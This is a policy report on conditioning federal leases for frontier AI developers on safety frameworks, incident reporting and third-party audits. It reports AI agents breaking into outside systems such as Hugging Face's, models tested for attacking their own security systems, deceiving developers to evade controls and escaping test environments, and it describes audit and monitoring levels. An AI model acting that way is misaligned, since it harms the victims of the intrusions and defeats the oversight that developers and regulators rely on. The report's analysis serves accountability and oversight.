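| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators, graded by seven reviewers | Public material and a company survey, to June 2026 | F to C+ overall, F to B− for frameworks |

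The SaferAI scores are low partly because the benchmark is ambitious. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written on each criterion would still score 54%. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. The gap is widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks the decision-makers. The best provisions there would together score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, even the best provisions together would score 39%. Nobody has written good rules on that yet, so an agency can't simply demand them.

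SaferAI's team scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could earn full marks for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. The scores also depend on judgement. The team gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another project, AI Lab Watch, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%, because it looked at a broader range of evidence. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, and discloses this.

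Wang's team measured something closer to adherence, but only from what companies chose to make public. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may protect their weights well but not say so, for sensible security reasons, and others on the list hardly develop models at all. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body, but only 17% matches the company scores it reports. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on 363 of 480 (76%), compared with about half if two people guessed at random on yes-or-no questions.

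The Future of Life Institute's grades would be the hardest to use in a contract. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a company that lost a lease over its grade couldn't find out why it got that grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks but still got a D− for them, largely because of the Chinese rules they work under. The overall grade also depends partly on whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which an agency could hardly defend as a condition of a lease.

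An agency would do better to borrow individual criteria than scores, because two officials will usually agree on whether a framework names the person who approves a release, but not on whether it deserves 34% or 33%.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic released the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It removed the company's commitment to pause even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with other companies that weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

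If Anthropic had signed a lease a month earlier that required it to "follow its published safety framework", the rewrite would not have breached the lease. An inspector could have found full compliance in both January and March, even though Anthropic had removed the promise that mattered most to many outside observers between the two visits.

Writing the old version into the lease would have helped only to a limited extent, because that version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones and Anthropic would add little risk. Anthropic said that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. To enforce the pause, an agency would therefore have had to establish what a rival's model could do and how well the rival protected it. The agency would also have had nothing to check until a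 model reached a threshold without the required safeguards.

The lease would also have had to specify which framework applied, because a tenant with two might reasonably point to the less comprehensive one. In December 2025, shortly before the Californian law took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling's team judged the new framework less comprehensive than the policy.

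According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' view that the changes had undermined frameworks across the industry. But Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ after its rewrite, and its grade for frameworks was still the best of the nine developers, so any loss of reputation was too small to lower its ranking.

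### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, so this was the first test of the commitment to halt development.

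OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It released Astra on 3 September and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

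OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model. Whether OpenAI complied depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. On a generous reading it did, because it had specified the safeguards by the time it restarted the large run, four days before it declared Astra Critical. On a stricter reading it did not, because Astra had its abilities before OpenAI announced them, and smaller-scale work under stricter controls is not a halt. OpenAI said it paused for two weeks to harden its systems after the Hugging Face attack, and did not present the pause as the halt its framework required.

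An inspector checking whether OpenAI followed its framework would need to know when the company first had evidence that Astra was at the Critical level, when it adopted written standards for such models, and what training it did in between. *Path to Astra* mentions new requirements but does not say whether they are the Critical standards the framework called for. Even with this information, the inspector would be relying on OpenAI's own judgement of when a model has reached the Critical level and when its standards are good enough.

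Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in cyber tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, and OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the refusals. But OpenAI's framework only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sets no figure, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% is enough.

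OpenAI was also revising the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August, two weeks before the Critical decision. The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied in September matches the one from April 2025, so it didn't move the threshold to avoid crossing it. A condition that only required OpenAI to follow the current version of its framework would have allowed it to move the threshold.

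Even careful readers can confuse versions of a framework. Help Net Security's report on Astra listed harmful persuasion among the risk areas in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI had stopped tracking that risk in the April 2025 revision.

### Why a developer's own framework is a weak yardstick

One problem with requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks is that it penalises ambitious promises. Suppose one developer makes 20 firm promises in its framework and another makes four. If each promise independently has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, through error or commercial pressure, the first developer has a 64% chance of breaking at least one that year and the second has a 19% chance. An agency that enforces both frameworks to the letter is therefore more likely to find a breach at the company that promised more.

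This matters little under the Californian law, which limits fines to $1 million per violation. The first developer can expect to break one promise a year and the second 0.2, so their expected annual fines are at most $1 million and $200,000, small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million. But if a $500 million lease were at stake, lawyers for the first developer would advise it to delete 16 promises or change "will" to "may". The incentive to promise less grows with the value of the public input.

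The developer can also amend its framework after signing, when the agency has lost most of its bargaining power. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, the framework said only that xAI "may" do these things. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to hold the company to.

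Some frameworks also make a company's duties depend on its competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular kind of attack. Once a rival releases a model that can do the same, Meta's duty may disappear even though its framework hasn't changed. To enforce such a framework, an agency would need to test other companies' models as well as the developer's own, and if one company lowered its standards, the conditions on the others would loosen too.

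### The case for letting frameworks change

Developers can fairly reply to some of this criticism that they write frameworks about capabilities that do not yet exist and learn as they go. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it made AI self-improvement a separate category because the risk and the tests for it differ from those for models that act autonomously. It moved autonomous replication to a research list because it thought the threat was not yet understood well enough to measure.

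In 2026, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that earlier versions of the problems had contaminated the result, and it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A lease that named ExploitBench as the required test would have left inspectors checking a test that could no longer tell models apart. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes cutting the company's training clusters off from the internet, requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The April 2025 text required few of these steps.

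Rigid promises also worsen the problem that Coglianese and Lazer found with firms that must act on their own studies. If a test result would force a company to stop training, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold.

But new knowledge mainly justifies changes to tests, thresholds and safeguards. It doesn't explain why Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal review councils with "appropriate governance function", or why most of the retreat from pause pledges happened. Companies have defended that retreat largely by pointing to their competitors. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one, but it is a reason for common rules. OpenAI itself has proposed shared standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).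 Companies would prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this.

### Minimum content, notice and a frozen version

An agency can reduce the reward for weak frameworks by setting minimum requirements for their content. For each danger the framework covers, it could require a threshold, a test for it and the safeguards that will be in place before training or release continues. It could also require a named decision-maker, a second body that can reverse the decision, and a dated report on every model. Some frameworks already have similar provisions. Of the twelve that SaferAI scored, ten had at least moderately clear rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, and two provided for a board committee with real authority over risk.

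Requiring minimum content works least well for thresholds. OpenAI's proposal for common limits relies mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check, and that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. An agency that adopted the measure today would be relying on the developer's own calculations. Companies may also do only the minimum, although that would still be an improvement for most of them.

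Officials can cheaply and easily check whether a developer has given notice of changes to its safety framework. The Californian law allows a developer to publish its reasons up to 30 days after a change. A lease could require 60 days' notice before a change, with a marked-up copy, so that officials could see within an hour where "will" had become "may". Notice would have exposed the xAI and Google DeepMind changes early. It would have made no difference to Anthropic's change, which was already public and explained, unless the agency also had the power to object.

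Freezing a version in the contract gives the agency that power, because the developer has to follow the text attached to the lease, whatever it later publishes. This would have stopped OpenAI's rewrite from affecting its duties in August. But over 25 years a frozen text would become badly out of date, and a company that expects its text to be frozen will offer one that commits it to little. Freezing is therefore useful only if the contract also sets minimum content for the framework.

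A workable compromise is to let the tenant change its methods, provided it maintains the level of protection. It could strengthen its framework or replace an outdated test as long as it gave notice. To weaken a safeguard or remove a decision-maker's veto, it would need the agency's written consent or an independent assessor's finding that the new version protects at least as well. In an emergency it could act first and explain afterwards. Some changes would still cause arguments, because a company may replace one protection with another of a different kind, and the agency would need expert advice to compare them.

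The attached text would also have to define the words that caused trouble in the Astra case. "Halt" could mean no further training of the model or its successors above a stated amount of computing, and "specified" could mean that the agency has received the written standard before training resumes. On a leased site, the utility's meter would then provide a rough check, because the agency could ask the developer why a data centre was still drawing full power when a large training run should have stopped.

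## Incident reporting

An agency that holds a developer to its safety framework also needs to know when a safeguard fails. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model or its safeguards failed in a defined way. Neither Biden's land order nor the chip export rules required such reports. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems, and in some cases months passed before anyone outside the developer heard about it.

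### The parts of a reporting duty

The value of a reporting duty depends on which events count, how long the developer has to report them and when that period starts, who receives the report, who else may read it, and what happens if the developer doesn't report. Three texts already set out such duties for frontier developers: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act; and the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of its voluntary code for AI providers.

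| Part | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
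| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer concludes that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
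| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No rule in the reporting commitment itself; the AI Act has general confidentiality rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

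The information on EU fines comes from Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Both American laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only the large developers that must publish a framework face a penalty for failing to report.

The American definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not normally have to report it in California or New York until somebody was hurt. The EU code treats the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. An agency that wants to protect weights therefore needs a broader definition in its lease than the American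 one.

The European definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking. The code's glossary defers to the AI Act on any term the Act defines, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer could argue that a break-in that damaged nothing was not a serious incident, although the code sets a deadline for reporting it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that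 escape a test environment.

Under SB 53, a company that is still investigating can claim it hasn't "discovered" an incident. The RAISE Act makes this harder, because its reporting period starts once the company has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe an incident occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law, but the earlier start may matter just as much. In all three texts, the start of the reporting period depends on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its agents badly can delay reporting indefinitely.

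### What the rules would have required in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show how much depends on these details. None of them is known to have injured anyone.

On 18 June, OpenAI agents reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April.

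The table shows when a report would have been due if each incident had qualified and each rule had applied. Only SB 53 was fully in force throughout. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act against model providers until 2 August, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

| Case | When the developer knew | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | Some day in August | 16 August to 15 September | 4 August to 3 September | 6 August to 5 September |
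| Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Between April and 30 July | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after discovery | 5 days after discovery |

OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed the New York and European deadlines whatever day in August it learned of the incident. It would have met the Californian deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on 26 August or later. None of the three rules would have required OpenAI to notify Australia, because they require reports to officials in Sacramento, New York and Brussels. The rules also do not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agents entered, which may need the news most urgently.

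A deadline that runs from the developer's knowledge may also not start until after an incident is public. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's delay of about three months or more does not by itself prove a breach, because it is not known when anyone at Anthropic first noticed the incident.

It is doubtful that any of the three incidents qualified under the two American laws. They caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage, so only the clause on deceiving the developer could apply, and it requires the behaviour to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and has an obvious interest in deciding that it does not.

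This may help to explain how California responded. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance law and the law against unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It wants $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. California may have had other reasons for suing this way, since the suit also seeks to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

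### Late reports and missing ones

An agency can catch a late report by comparing the date the developer discovered the incident with the date it reported it, but none of the three texts requires a report to include the date of discovery. The American laws require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but the dates it requires are the start and end of the incident. An agency should ask for the date an employee first saw evidence of the incident and the message or alert that shows it.

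If a developer files no report, officials have no date to compare, and they can't tell whether it had no incidents, failed to notice them, decided they didn't qualify for reporting, or hid them. Each case calls for a different response, and only hiding incidents is dishonest.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty applies. In other cases, companies have briefed officials informally. A Commission official said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told it of the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.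 Informal briefings are quick, but they may leave no written account of causes and fixes that an inspector can check a year later.

### How to find missing reports

The most direct method is to require the developer to log every suspected incident, including near misses and events it decided not to report, with its reasons. An inspector then reads a sample. If the log has 200 entries, including 10 that the developer should have reported but didn't, an inspector who reads 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The log also reveals good-faith disagreements about what counts as a reportable incident, which the agency can settle before they cause problems.

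The EU code already requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years. The Commission wants companies to track relevant information continuously, because by the time a company learns of an incident, that information is often scattered and easily overwritten (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office first used its power to demand documents on 29 August 2026, when it sent developers of advanced models formal requests about safety, security and monitoring (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). An American agency has no such general power over developers, so it would have to write the right to see incident records into its lease or loan.

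A log contains only what employees noticed and wrote down, so the agency also needs information from victims, such as Hugging Face, and from independent researchers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers documented 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was prompt.

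Victims often don't know whose agent harmed them, and some incidents have no outside victim, such as when a model disables its own monitoring inside the company. Victims also need somewhere to complain. California and New York let members of the public report incidents, but their offices must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The AI Office has a complaints tool, but according to Help Net Security it doesn't cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which include incident reporting under Article 55. Companies that build products on a provider's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. A hacked company that isn't one of these customers appears to have no formal way to complain that the developer failed to report the incident.

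Suppliers can also provide evidence of incidents. A utility or cloud host may see a data centre shut down abruptly, and a security contractor called in after a break-in has its own invoices and reports. A lease could allow the agency to ask these suppliers directly.

Employees are the best source when a company knows about an incident and hides it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The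 RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from staff and contractors, and its officials can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are.

An auditor who sees a developer's internal records can also tell the agency whether they contain incidents that the developer should have reported.

The easiest step is to require a quarterly report even when nothing has happened. An executive would sign a statement that the company knows of no unreported incident. If the company has hidden one, someone must either disclose it or risk prosecution for a false statement. This would not reveal incidents that the company never noticed.

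### When honest reporting looks worse

Suppose that firm A reports 18 of its 20 incidents in a year, while firm B hides all but 6 of its 30. An official who sees only the reports will conclude that A is three times as dangerous as B, even though B had more incidents.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents reported | 18 | 6 |
| Share reported | 90% | 20% |
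| Incidents not reported | 2 | 24 |
| Total charge at $1 million per report | $18 million | $6 million |
| Expected charge at $10 million per hidden incident, if the agency finds a quarter of them | $5 million | $60 million |

If the agency charges for each report, A pays three times as much as B and learns to report less. If it instead charges for each hidden incident, B pays twelve times as much as A. For simplicity, the example treats every unreported incident as hidden, although A may have overlooked the two it didn't report.

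The agency can't see the numbers in the first row, but it can estimate them from victims' reports. For example, if victims independently report ten incidents at each firm and nine of the ten at A also appear in A's own reports, then A probably reports about 90% of its incidents and had about 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20. If only two of the ten at B appear in B's reports, then B probably reports about 20% of its incidents and had about 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30.

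Ten victim reports give only a rough estimate. B's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and A's from about 55% to almost 100%. That is enough to show which firm to inspect, but not to set a fine. Companies are also most likely to report the incidents that victims have already noticed, so the estimate will usually overstate the share they report.

Officials do use raw incident counts. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand misaligned activity by its models, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Bonta may well be right that OpenAI was careless, but the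 count of 80 can't show that, because it depends on how hard OpenAI and others looked. A rival that never searched its logs would have a lower count.

### Punishing concealment, not the count

An agency should punish a developer for hiding an incident, and should not hold the number of reports against it. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a firm $2 million in staff time and bad publicity, and that the agency finds a quarter of hidden incidents. A firm that cares only about money will then report an incident if the penalty for hiding it is above $8 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million gives an expected loss of at most $250,000, well below the $2 million cost of reporting. If the agency also charged $1 million for each reported incident, reporting would cost $3 million and the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $12 million.

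Under the rule, a company whose agents damage a hospital's systems still owes compensation, and a state can still sue. But the agency doesn't penalize the company for reporting the damage, either by ending the lease or by marking it down when it next bids. According to lawyers at act legal, the European Commission similarly holds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this position has yet to be tested in practice.

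### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation has the longest experience with this approach. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

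The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report close calls. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

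Pilots, controllers and others have sent NASA well over a million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes if it is safe to do so. How much the reports have improved flight safety is unclear, because airlines adopted better cockpit equipment and training over the same decades. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

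Denmark comes closer to a direct test of the rule. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and others, promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and made failure to report an offence. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after, according to a 2003 account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. Danish airspace can't have become 60 times as dangerous in a year, so controllers must have left most problems unreported before the change. Part of the increase probably came from minor events that nobody had previously thought worth reporting, and a before-and-after comparison in one small country can't separate the effect of promising protection from the effect of threatening punishment for silence.

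Protecting companies that report their own violations has a worse record. The FAA also spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and stop it at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on nearly 50 aircraft. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the airline kept flying them for about another week, on more than 1,400 flights, and an FAA supervisor knowingly allowed it. The case became public because FAA inspectors took it to Congress. A rule that punishes only concealment would have let Southwest off, because it had reported the violation. Protection therefore has to depend on fixing the problem, and someone other than the official who receives the reports should check that the company has done so.

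The comparison between pilots and frontier developers is weak in some respects. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but readers could easily guess which of a handful of developers an anonymised report described. A pilot who reports protects a personal licence, while a company's lawyers and executives also consider lawsuits and investors when deciding whether to report. Protection from the agency that owns the land would not stop a state attorney general from taking action. An agency can still copy the aviation rule's limits by protecting prompt reports of near misses and accidental failures, but not deliberate violations or incidents that do serious harm.

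### Writing the duty into a lease

A lease could require the developer to report any unauthorised access to its weights, and any case in which its agents enter an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from the same starting point as in New York, suits a first notice, which can be a few lines long. The EU code's schedule is sensible for later reports, with an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer should notify the affected organisation at the same time as the agency. Near misses can stay in the log, where inspectors can read them. Under the EU code, developers provide data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

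Exemptions in California and New York keep incident reports to those states confidential, but reports to a federal agency fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act. That Act protects confidential business information but has no specific exemption for AI incidents, so the lease should require developers to mark such information when they file. The agency must also avoid forbidding a tenant to discuss incidents with anyone else. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so such a ban could cancel the tenant's duty to report incidents to California.

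Developers will object to reporting the same incident to several authorities. Under both state laws, the state may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rule if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A leasing agency could therefore base its clause on published federal guidance that meets both states' tests, so that developers could follow one set of rules. They would still have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government.

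## Third-party audits and government testing

A leasing agency could answer many of its questions from a developer's test results, access logs, incident records and minutes of release decisions, but it has few people who can judge them. It can ask an outside auditor to examine them or rely on government specialists who test the models directly. Either way, it has to decide how far to trust a conclusion it couldn't have reached alone.

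### What an auditor does

Auditors draw on non-public information, whereas scorecards grade published safety frameworks. An audit starts with a claim that evidence could disprove, such as that the company ran its cyberattack tests on the version of the model it later released and that its safety group saw the results before the release. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to audit. When the audit is a condition of a lease, the agency should write the claim, because a company will choose one that lets it pass.

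To check this claim, the auditor then needs the test logs, the tested and released versions of the model, the record of the decision and interviews with the people who made it. A company can protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises, or by showing the most sensitive files to only a few of them. Miles Brundage of the auditing non-profit AVERI and 47 co-authors argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that if a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

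To test the claim, the auditor can rerun a sample of the company's tests and compare fingerprints of the tested and released models. Writing down in advance what counts as a pass helps stop anyone from adjusting the standard afterwards. The company should not train on the auditor's questions, or its next model may have learned the answers.

Before concluding, the auditor shows the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and records any objections. The final report states what the auditor examined and left out, how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and any reservations. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and letting the company publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An agency should insist on the full report, because a company that shortens it will be tempted to cut the reservations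 first.

The conclusion also has to state when it expires by naming the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. Brundage et al. suggest checking things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to invalidate a conclusion. A lease would need its own list of events that trigger a review, which could include a new model, the removal of a safeguard and any incident the developer has to report.

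### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's findings. Two auditors may both report that they found no problems, even if one spent three weeks with a model and the other spent three years inside the company. The levels don't rate the company's safeguards, so an audit at a high level could still find that they are very poor.

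| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Deliberate concealment; systems outside the audit | $300,000 to $600,000 |
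| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; part of the model's internal workings, logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, relevant staff and records of computing use | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
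| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper's cost figures are, by its own account, rough guesses. Many of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or set standards for evaluating them, so they would benefit from more demand for audits.

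The higher levels guard against drawing the wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct examination of one part. A developer's flagship product may be well controlled while its researchers use an internal version with fewer restrictions. An engineer may relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. The public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded research server.

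At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical finding is that the auditor found no evidence within three weeks that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If testers made 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tries 500 times will probably succeed about five times. A skilled attacker might succeed more often, because they won't choose attempts at random.

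AAL-1 counts as current best practice because it was the highest level anyone had reached when Brundage's team surveyed the field in December 2025. Most outside evaluators get much less access, often only what any customer has. The team's examples of AAL-1 include METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR read the company's methods and evidence, including evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. In another analysis, METR saw an unredacted safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were excessive.

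AAL-2 relies much less on what the company says. The auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, removes the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and interviews people in several departments to learn whether they follow the written policy. The auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers use, but assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that nobody is trying to deceive the audit team.

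### Why the top two levels are out of reach

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor has to establish that the company has left nothing important out. This is much harder than checking what the company shows, because an employee can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and switching off a safeguard may take one line of code.

Auditors could look for hidden training by accounting for all of a company's computing. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and can explain 98% of their use over a year. The other 2% is about 17.5 million chip-hours. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, so the unexplained use would cover more than half of a training run that size. Auditors would need very accurate records and a way to check that the company hadn't altered them.

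Auditors also need information that companies need to keep secret. Giving an auditor full access to every model adds one more person who could leak it. Cryptographers can prove a fact about a file without revealing the file, but their methods still need far too much computing power for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried running an evaluation inside a sealed area of an Nvidia chip, which kept each side's information hidden from the other. They have done this only with small models that were not in commercial use.

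In January 2026, Brundage's team expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of that year, once companies and auditors had agreed how to protect trade secrets and standardise methods. The team guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

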